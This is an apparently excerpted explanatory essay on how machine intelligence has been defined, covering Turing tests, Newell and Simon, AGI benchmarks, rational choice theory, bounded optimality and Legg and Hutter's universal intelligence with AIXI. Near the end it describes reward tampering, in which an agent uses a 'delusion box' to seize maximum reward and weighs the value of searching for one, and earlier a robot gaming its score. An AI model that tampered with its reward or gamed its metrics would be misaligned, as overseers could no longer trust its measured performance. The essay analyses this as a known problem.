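Later results depend on the form of the test. *Who are you?* describes an earlier version in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They were right in 60 per cent of the games against a model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish-language test in May 2026 in which judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the judges. People did better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), they classified about 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly. Turing deliberately excluded voices, so this result doesn't count against a machine that passes the test as he defined it, but it shows how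 much a convincing imitation depends on what the interrogator can observe.

### Imitating thought

A Turing test does not show how the machine arrived at its answers, which is what Newell and Simon wanted to know. Holme and Tsvetkova report that Newell and Simon explicitly denied taking their inspiration from Turing.

Newell and Simon asked people to talk while solving problems, and transcribed what they said. They then inferred from the transcript how the person was processing information, a step Waterman and Newell call protocol analysis. Next, Newell and Simon wrote a program to solve the same problems, ruling out methods that people can't use, such as very fast arithmetic. They compared the program's trace, a record of its steps, with the transcript. Where the two differed, they changed the program and tried again. Over time, they extended the method to new kinds of task.

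Suppose someone multiplies 27 by 14 and says, "Twenty-seven tens are 270, four twenty-sevens are 108, so 378." A pocket calculator also gets 378, and with a suitable delay its answer would look the same to an interrogator. But it would fail as a simulation of thought, because it never splits 14 into 10 and 4. A program that split the number and sometimes forgot to carry a digit, as people do, would be a better simulation even though it made more mistakes.

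A program of this kind is a theory of how people think, and a transcript can prove it wrong. Holme and Tsvetkova quote Edward Feigenbaum, another pioneer of AI, who observed in 1963 that a simulation will not run if its author forgets a necessary mechanism, whereas a gap in a verbal theory can go unnoticed. The transcripts are imperfect evidence, because people can put only part of their thinking into words and somebody has to interpret what they say. Waterman and Newell began to automate the interpretation with PAS-I, a program that described how a speaker's knowledge changed as the speaker worked through a problem.

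This definition of intelligence is far stricter than Turing's test. A chess program that beat every grandmaster would not qualify unless it chose its moves roughly as grandmasters do. That requirement is sensible for a psychologist, but an engineer who wants a program that plays well has little reason to accept it.

### Measuring machines against people

Several current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human breadth of abilities, still measure machines against people but no longer require them to pass for people. Adding instantly would reveal a machine in Turing's game, but it wouldn't count against the machine under these definitions.

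*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on the psychology of human intelligence testing, even though psychologists already had a definition. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which mental abilities tend to go together. The measure covers ten broad, equally weighted abilities and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. One question asks whether a shopper picking up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Another asks the system to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation.

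| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
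| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now out of date, but the uneven profile is informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Developers often compensate by letting a model take in a lot of text at once, so that it can refer back to information it can't store. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness. Like Newell and Simon, they care somewhat about how a system gets its results.

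Because the list of abilities is fixed in advance, developers can't leave out the ones their system lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, but finds that the definition leaves out the ability to act independently and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

The equal weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed would earn nine points towards AGI even if it could remember nothing new. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this, writing that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. How the scores are combined matters as much as how they are weighted. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give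 GPT-5 a total of zero, and the psychology of human abilities does not determine which calculation is right.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI by the range of human cognitive tasks a system can do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole human range, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg would first give a system a broad set of tests. If it passed, teams of people with full access to its details would spend months looking for an ordinary mental task it couldn't do. This resembles Turing's interrogation, except that the examiners look for tasks the machine can't do and ignore signs that it is a machine. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected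 full AGI three to six years after that.

### Why use humans as the standard?

Researchers who define intelligence as rational action think human behaviour is the wrong target. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) discusses experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that people often depart from the rules of rational choice. He argues that engineers can't learn what to build from such findings, because "We're not aiming to copy humans" and much of what people do is an accident of evolution. Even the human brain may not be arranged in the best way. Turing accepted part of this point, since he thought it would be "idiotic" to try to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream. Jones and Bergen's experiment also supports it, because the persona that made GPT-4.5 more convincing made it less useful.

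Russell notes that many researchers now explain some apparent human mistakes as the results of a program that is very well designed for the brain's limited hardware. But this gives engineers little reason to copy the mistakes, because a computer has different limits, so the best program for it may well be different.

The main reply is that people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone agrees on. Legg came to this view after trying to define intelligence by a mathematical formula that covered every possible task and gave simpler ones more weight. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that a task's simplicity depends on the computer it is described for, and the mathematics doesn't single out a computer. Since someone has to choose, he would choose a weighting that favours the kinds of environment people live in. Human intelligence is known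 to be possible and powerful, and a machine that matched it could do much of the mental work in the economy. Human scores also give results a common scale, because people who disagree about every formula can still understand "as good as a typical adult".

Russell himself compares machines with people. In the same essay, he criticises the learning systems of 2017 for needing thousands or millions of examples where a person may need one or two. He treats people as proof that learning from so few examples is possible, but doesn't suggest that machines should learn in the same way.

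This reply justifies using people as a yardstick, but the imitation-based definition claims more than that. The Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water, yet being hot doesn't mean resembling water. A human yardstick also has an upper limit. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so the scale cannot measure any later improvement in mathematics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also defines AGI by human-level cognition, but his proposed test, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'It's Soon'*, goes well beyond what most people can do. The test is whether a system trained only on what scientists knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did. The examiners would need to check the physics, but they would have no reason to check whether the system had thought like Einstein.

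## Intelligence as rational action

The objective-based definition measures any machine's intelligence by what the machine achieves. Examiners applying it to Hassabis's test would check the physics and ignore how the system had reached it. The best argument for this definition is that thinking, remembering and learning are useful mainly because they help an agent act well, so Russell describes intelligence as "the ability to act successfully". If an ability matters only as much as it adds to success, nobody has to list mental abilities and argue about their weights. For example, a family doctor, unlike a chess player, needs to remember last week's conversations to do the job well.

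Success here means expected success. Russell and Norvig imagine someone who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a door falls off a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational, given what the person could see.

### From Aristotle to the standard model

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal the patient, only about how. Early AI researchers took a similar view. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), McCarthy proposed in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals, and Newell strongly reaffirmed the idea in 1981. But this rule doesn't help an agent choose when every available action might fail, as is often true of a doctor's treatments.

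Antoine Arnauld dealt with uncertainty in a logic textbook that he and Pierre Nicole published in 1662, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in its entry *Port Royal Logic*. One of their examples is a lottery that offers 20,000 crowns for a stake of one crown. People buy tickets because they think about the prize and forget the odds. If losing is 30,000 times as likely as winning, a ticket is worth on average 20,000 / 30,001, or about two-thirds of a crown. Daniel Bernoulli later measured outcomes by utility instead of money. Russell also credits the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort with noticing that a rational agent may have to act at random in a game. For example, a footballer who always shoots penalties to the left will soon stop scoring because goalkeepers will expect it.

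In the standard model, people specify the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Suppose a company wants software to get a van from its depot to a shop. If the company knows the driving times, it can use a planner. It gives the planner a cost function (minutes on the road) and a goal criterion (the van is at the shop), and the planner finds the quickest sequence of actions that meets the criterion. The ring road takes 10 + 8 = 18 minutes and the town centre takes 6 + 15 = 21, so the planner picks the ring road.

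If traffic is unpredictable and nobody knows the delays, the company can use reinforcement learning instead. It supplies a reward function, such as −1 for every minute of driving, and a discount factor. After many trips, the program might learn to go through the centre before eight in the morning and take the ring road after that. The two programs work very differently, but both fit the standard model. Russell points out that much work outside AI fits it too, since control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected losses and economists maximise utility.

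### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

All this assumes that a single number can represent what an agent wants, which isn't obvious. Someone choosing a job may care about pay, status and their commute, which aren't measured in the same units. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number is enough for any agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways.

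The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states the conditions in terms of prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Take an agent choosing between a trip to Rome, a trip to the Alps and a week at home:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers Rome to the Alps and the Alps to home, it prefers Rome to home.
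- **Continuity.** For an agent with those preferences, there is some probability p at which the Alps for certain are exactly as good as a gamble that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers Rome to the Alps, it also prefers "heads Rome, tails home" to "heads the Alps, tails home".

If the agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Continuity gives a way to find the utilities. If Rome has a utility of 1 and home has 0, and the agent is indifferent between the Alps and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Rome and a 30 per cent chance of home, then the Alps have a utility of 0.7.

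The theorem requires only that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, not that the agent calculate expected utilities. It also doesn't restrict what the agent prefers, so someone who would rather stay at home than go anywhere can satisfy the axioms too.

The usual defence of requiring preferences to meet these conditions is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Three philosophers published the classic example in 1955. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by Johan Gustafsson, gives a version in which an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. The academic starts with A. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The academic likes every swap but ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

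An academic who foresees the trick can refuse the second swap, so Gustafsson gives a version that works even on someone with foresight. The dean first offers to settle the matter by letting the academic keep A for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the academic refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would swap A for C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would choose B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20, and an academic who prefers A to B strongly enough will pay. Refusing all three offers would have left the academic with A for free.

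Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, doubts that arguments like this reveal a fault in the preferences themselves. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to the Alps, the Alps to home, and home to Rome. Maurice thinks it would look cowardly to stay at home when he could be mountaineering, but not when he could be in Rome. Offered all three, he may happily choose Rome. Levy argues that choices between pairs need not determine the choice from a larger set.

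Maurice's preferences form a cycle only if "home, having turned down the Alps" and "home, having turned down Rome" count as the same outcome. But if people can split outcomes whenever they like, nobody ever violates transitivity, so the axiom rules nothing out. Levy and Gustafsson both see this problem but disagree about what remains once some splits are ruled out. The dispute matters less for machines than for people, because a machine's designer can decide which differences between outcomes count.

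Transitivity is also among the easier axioms to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the decisiveness that completeness requires "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", though Gustafsson thinks money pumps support completeness too. The only argument he finds for continuity is almost, but not quite, a money pump. So the theorem gives a good reason to describe a consistent agent by a utility function, but a weaker reason to think every rational agent must have one.

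### Why chess defeats perfect rationality

A perfectly rational agent would always choose the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. In principle, a chess program can come close by examining every continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. Russell and Subramanian estimate that such a program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. At three minutes a move, that is about 10⁵² seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, so the program would run out of time in its first game. The theoretically best player takes the clock into account, but no program can play that way either, because the clock runs while it works out the best move.

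Russell concluded that AI could not take utility maximisation as its goal, because machines can't maximise utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny and fully visible part of the world.

The statistician Leonard Savage had noticed the same difficulty in 1967. Suppose someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what they already know, so a perfectly rational person would bet correctly. A real person would have to compute the digit, which could cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, but suspected that doing so would lead to paradox.

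### Four definitions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that AI researchers might try to give their machines. The table applies them to chess.

| Property | What the agent does | At the chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always takes the action with the highest expected utility | Finds the best move with no delay |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns what was the best action when it started thinking | Finds the best move long after losing on time |
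| Metalevel rationality | Does the best possible thinking for each decision, allowing for the time that thinking takes | Analyses exactly the right lines, but needs time to work out which those are |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the best program for its machine | Scores as many points as that computer can |

Much of classical AI aimed at calculative rationality. Researchers designed programs that would make the right decisions given unlimited time, then added shortcuts until the programs ran fast enough. Russell and Subramanian suspected but could not prove that this was a poor starting point.

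Metalevel rationality is the obvious remedy, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed something like it in 1971. But Savage's worry applies to it too, because deciding what to think about is itself thinking and can be harder than the original decision. An agent that tried to account for this extra thinking would have to decide how long to spend deciding, and so on.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it applies to the whole program. A designer doesn't ask whether each move, or each piece of analysis, was the best possible. The question is whether some other program would have done better over all the situations the machine is likely to face. In symbols, the best program is

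l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

- M is the machine, with its fixed speed and memory.
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them.
- Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running l on M: what the agent does at each moment, for every possible history of percepts. Doing nothing because the program is still thinking counts as behaviour.
- E is the class of environments the agent may face, with a probability for each.
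- U is the utility function, which gives a number to everything that happens in an environment from start to finish.
- V is the expected utility, taken over the environments in E.
- "argmax" means the l for which V is highest.

The formula for perfect rationality is almost the same, but it takes the maximum over all conceivable behaviour, including behaviour that no program could produce in time. Restricting the choice to L_M guarantees that there is at least one best program, because a computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For a machine with 8 megabytes, the number is 2 to the power 67,108,864, which has about 20 million digits.

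Lieder (2020) describes the version that psychologists apply to people, called resource rationality, in which a human brain takes the place of M.

### Sorting the mail

Finding the best of all those chess programs is hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian chose a smaller problem that they could solve completely. A machine in a sorting office scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It can read the postcode with several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time. When a signal indicates its arrival, the machine must sort the current letter using its best answer so far, or reject that letter if it has no answer. The "program" is the list of networks to run, in order.

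An example with invented numbers shows why this is more complicated than it sounds. A quick network takes 2 seconds and is right 60 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

The quick network finishes in time with probability 0.8, so on its own it scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The slow one finishes in time with probability 0.4 and scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the machine runs the quick network first and then the slow one, the answers are ready after 2 and 8 seconds. The signal comes between those times with probability 0.6, and the machine uses the quick answer. It comes later with probability 0.2, and the machine uses the slow answer. The score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54.

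| Program | Score on this machine | Score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Slow network only | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.54 | 0.72 |

On the faster machine, the slow network alone overtakes the quick one alone. A different environment can also change which program is best. If a letter arrived exactly every 7 seconds, the best program for the original machine would run only the slow network, scoring 0.9, because running both would take 8 seconds.

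Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks that each took between 1 and 40 seconds to run. An optimal program can always run its networks in order of increasing accuracy, but that still leaves 2⁴⁰ possible lists, or about a trillion. They gave a method that finds the best list in a number of steps proportional to the networks' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of networks, which is about 1.3 million here. At the best rate of arrival, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

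The strict property is fragile, since a slightly faster chip can turn the best program into the second best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker one, asymptotic bounded optimality, on the model of the way computer scientists compare algorithms. They ignore constant factors in speed and look at how an algorithm copes as problems get larger. A program l has the weaker property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

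V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V* is the program's worst result across all environments of complexity n. The program is basically sound if it needs only a faster machine to match any competitor. This criterion is useful only if k is fairly small.

With this slack, one program can handle deadlines that nobody knows in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, doubling each time. Suppose the real deadline is 5 seconds. The best program for 8 seconds is at least as good as the best for 5, and finishing it takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes it in 3.75 seconds, which meets the deadline. Because each run is twice as long as the one before, the total is always less than four times the real deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed is enough if the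 component programs are optimal.

### Choosing what to think about

The sorter's designers chose its computations in advance. In chess, different positions call for different analysis, and a program needs a way to choose as it goes along. Russell's answer is rational metareasoning, which means doing the computations that seem likely to improve the final decision fastest. Newell and Simon also wanted programs to search selectively, but they relied on rules of thumb about which positions looked promising. Russell treats a computation like any other action, with a cost and an expected benefit:

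Value of a computation = expected utility of the move chosen after it − expected utility of the move chosen without it − cost of the time

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.60 with move A, 0.55 with move B and 0.20 with move C. Each additional second of analysis lowers that chance by 0.01. If the program analyzes B for a second, its estimate for B is equally likely to rise to 0.70 or fall to 0.40. It would switch to B in the first case and stay with A at 0.60 in the second, for an average of 0.65, so the analysis is worth 0.65 − 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.04. If a second spent analyzing C could raise its estimate to 0.45 at most, the program would play A regardless of the result, and the analysis would be worth −0.01. When every available computation has a negative value, the program should stop computing and move.

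This explains why good players don't work out how they would punish a blunder the opponent is very unlikely to make. Russell reports very good results from using the method to control search in games. He also considers it more general than the usual approach, in which engineers write separate algorithms for two-player games, three-player games and games with dice, whereas people can learn backgammon without an engineer giving them a new algorithm.

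The method doesn't escape the regress by itself, because estimating the value of a computation also takes time. A program that did this thoroughly would have no time left to play, so in practice programs use quick approximations. Russell and Subramanian admit there is no reason to think the existing ones are optimal. By the standard of bounded optimality, an approximation is good enough if no other program would do better on the same machine.

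### What the definition leaves to others

The formula for bounded optimality gives an answer only after someone specifies M, E and U, and changing any of them can change the answer, as the mail sorter example shows.

Because bounded optimality depends on M, even a machine that can run only two programs, "always on" and "always off", has a bounded-optimal program, though that program is not intelligent in any ordinary sense. A badly written program on a large computer could be far more capable without being optimal. Russell argued again in 2016 that bounded optimality is closer to the informal idea of intelligence than rational agency is. It is closer in that it allows for the time thinking takes, but it measures how well a designer has used a machine. A better way to tell which of two agents is more intelligent is to compare their values of V in the same environments.

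Choosing E is manageable for a single task such as chess, where E is a population of opponents and a set of tournament rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on AI notes that for a generally intelligent agent, E would have to model the entire physical and social world, and calls this hopelessly difficult at present. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid the choice by including every environment a computer could simulate.

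The most serious omission concerns the utility function, U. It is taken as given, much as Aristotle's doctor takes healing as given, but healing is the right goal and U may not be. Russell and Subramanian say that U is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem, so the agent need not contain any representation of it. The theory can be used to rank two cleaning robots by the amount of dirt they collect, but the owner can't use it to discover that a robot could score well by tipping out dirt and collecting it again.

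Russell defends bounded optimality on the grounds that it "would necessarily have a solution", since some program performs the task it sets best. Perfect rationality sets a finite machine a task that no program can carry out, and asking what the machine should do when it can't calculate what it should do produces no useful answer. A definition like bounded optimality depends on outside information, but this is no more a defect than the best bridge's dependence on the river, the materials and the traffic.

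This reply answers the objection that rational action is an impossible standard, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian found it for lists of neural networks, but not for chess on an 8-megabyte PC. They expected that the best designs would be arcane and that learning would play a large part in discovering them. Modern training looks much like an approximate version of their formula. Engineers fix a network's architecture, a collection of training situations and a score, and an algorithm searches the network's possible settings for one that scores well. The algorithm seldom finds the best setting, and it takes the score as given.

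## A formula for intelligence across all environments

To apply bounded optimality, someone must first choose the environments and the utility function. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to remove both choices in *Universal Intelligence*. Their formula scores an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate, each with its own objective.

They began with existing definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70, and the formula draws mainly on ten from psychologists. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of "adapting oneself to circumstances". W. V. Bingham wrote of solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg wrote of achieving whatever a person wants in life. In all ten, intelligence is a property of an individual dealing with its surroundings. The definitions also connect intelligence with success, which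 implies a goal, and emphasize learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into a definition of their own, in which intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As in Russell's account, mental abilities matter only for their effect on success.

### Building the formula

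An agent needs some way to find out what its goal is. Trainers can't explain a goal to a dog in words, so they use treats, and Legg and Hutter use reward in much the same way. In their set-up, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent always tries to collect as much of it as possible. What earns reward differs from one environment to the next, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal.

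In one of their examples, the agent earns $1 if it correctly guesses how many of two tossed coins land heads. With fair coins, "one" wins half the time, while "zero" and "two" each win a quarter of the time. If each coin came up heads 90 per cent of the time, "two" would win 81 per cent of the time, and an intelligent agent would notice and switch to it.

The success of an agent π in an environment μ is V(π, μ), its expected total reward. This total depends on how many steps are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. A discount factor would determine which agent ranks higher, but it would build one planning horizon into the definition of intelligence. With a factor of 0.95, an agent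 looks only about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter instead require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a plain average over them is impossible and some have to count for more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence, also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple explanations will tend to score well.

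The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, the same notion that Chollet later used. Each extra bit halves the weight, which gives the full formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of agent π, and the sum runs over all computable environments in which reward stays within the limit. Complexity here is different from difficulty, since an elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

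*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does have a gap, because the razor concerns which explanation to believe, not which tests should count most. But any weights with a finite total must eventually shrink as complexity grows, because only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length and infinitely many have longer ones. The razor is therefore needed only to justify exactly how fast the weights shrink and how the simplest environments are ordered by weight.

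### Specialists and generalists

Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist scores 1 in the first and 0 in the other two, and a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.25** | **0.244** |

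The specialist wins by a small margin, so the formula doesn't penalise narrow ability as such. An agent's score depends on how much weight the formula gives to the environments where it does well. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores badly because chess takes a fairly long program to describe. If that program had 1,000 bits, a perfect record at chess would add to the score a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. The simple program would lose every game of chess, but it would learn something in a great many other environments.

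Unlike bounded optimality, the formula also takes no account of the time or memory an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They say they "simply do not care" that a gigantic table of stored answers could earn a very high score.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting weight of 2^(−K). As percepts arrive, it updates the weights by the ordinary rules of probability. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the weighted hypotheses.

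If A, B and C were the only possibilities, AIXI would start with weights in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. An observation that ruled out A would leave B with a probability of 80 per cent and C with 20 per cent. AIXI explores when the information seems likely to bring more reward later than AIXI gives up now to get it, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

No agent has a higher weighted average score than AIXI, though others can do better in particular environments. AIXI is impossible to build, because no procedure can compute K in general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the end point of a scale, with human-level AI and superintelligence at lower points. It says that its use of the score is "not literal" and is meant to give the idea of a scale some formal grounding.

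They also write that AIXI can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. They report that a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues lets an agent reason about worlds that contain other universal agents.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter express this as a dependence on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. On a different machine, the program for environment B might take 2 bits and the one for A might take 3. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.125 while the generalist's stayed at 0.244, and their ranking would reverse although neither agent had changed.

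A well-known theorem shows that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the interpreter. This extra length matters little when measuring the complexity of a long file. But in this formula the length is an exponent, so an interpreter of only 10 bits could change the weight of an environment by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

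Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the reference machine, the choice of machine can change an agent's score by almost the full range of the scale. For example, an environment can give no reward forever after the first action AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Similarly, any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine.

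A second construction keeps the measure unchanged but gives AIXI bad initial beliefs. Suppose the task is to predict a string of 0s and 1s, and consider a poor policy that gets a third of them right. Now add the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. If AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure of this, deviating is worth about 0.01 at most and following the policy is worth about 0.33, so it follows the policy. While it does, the hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as AIXI's ordinary beliefs, so no evidence can count against it. AIXI therefore keeps getting a third of the digits right, although guessing by coin toss would get half.

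One way to rule out such contrived machines is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. But someone then has to choose the standard machine. The test is also weaker than it looks, because by Leike and Hutter's bound the machine in the last example can imitate the ordinary one with at most 7 extra bits. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the mathematical object he was looking for does not exist.

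More exploration would help AIXI with its bad starting point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to escape any starting point must try actions it expects to have very bad or dangerous results. Exploration changes the agent, but an examiner would still have to choose which machine to use for the scoring.

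So the formula still requires the choice of environments that bounded optimality leaves open, but people make it by choosing a computer, which makes it easier to overlook. Two people who agree on the computer can still compare agents, and they could reasonably settle on the kind of weighting Legg later preferred, which favours the environments people live in.

### Testing real agents

Legg and Hutter answer the objection that nobody can compute the score by saying that a definition isn't a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although no finite set of tests can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness by a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

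Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test anyway. They avoided having to compute K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a given program, so short programs come up more often and the weighting takes care of itself. Each program acts as an environment for a fixed number of steps, and the agent's score is its average reward:

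Estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) × Σ (total reward in environment i)

N is the number of programs in the sample. Legg and Veness wrote the environments in a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, in which almost any random string is a valid program. Some programs never finish, and no method can identify all of them in advance, so the test discards any that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. About 90 per cent stay within the limit. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

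BF is a reference machine too, and Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine matters for agents of limited ability. A very simple language favours small abstract puzzles, like those in some IQ tests. A language based on lists would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists. They suggest that a complex machine resembling the real world would make the test a kind of simulated reality, but would be much harder to build.

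### Seizing the reward

The formula measures success only by reward, which causes trouble when an agent can tamper with its own reward signal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the problem precise in 2011 by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, including its reward. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their argument, a reward maximiser will use the box because doing so gives it a reward of 1 at every step, compared with an average of less than 1 otherwise.

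The agent may look for the box even if it doubts that the box exists. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, 1,000 steps remain, and the agent thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of finding a box if it gives up one step to look. Working throughout earns 800. Looking earns, on average, 0.1 × 999 + 0.9 × 799.2, or about 819.

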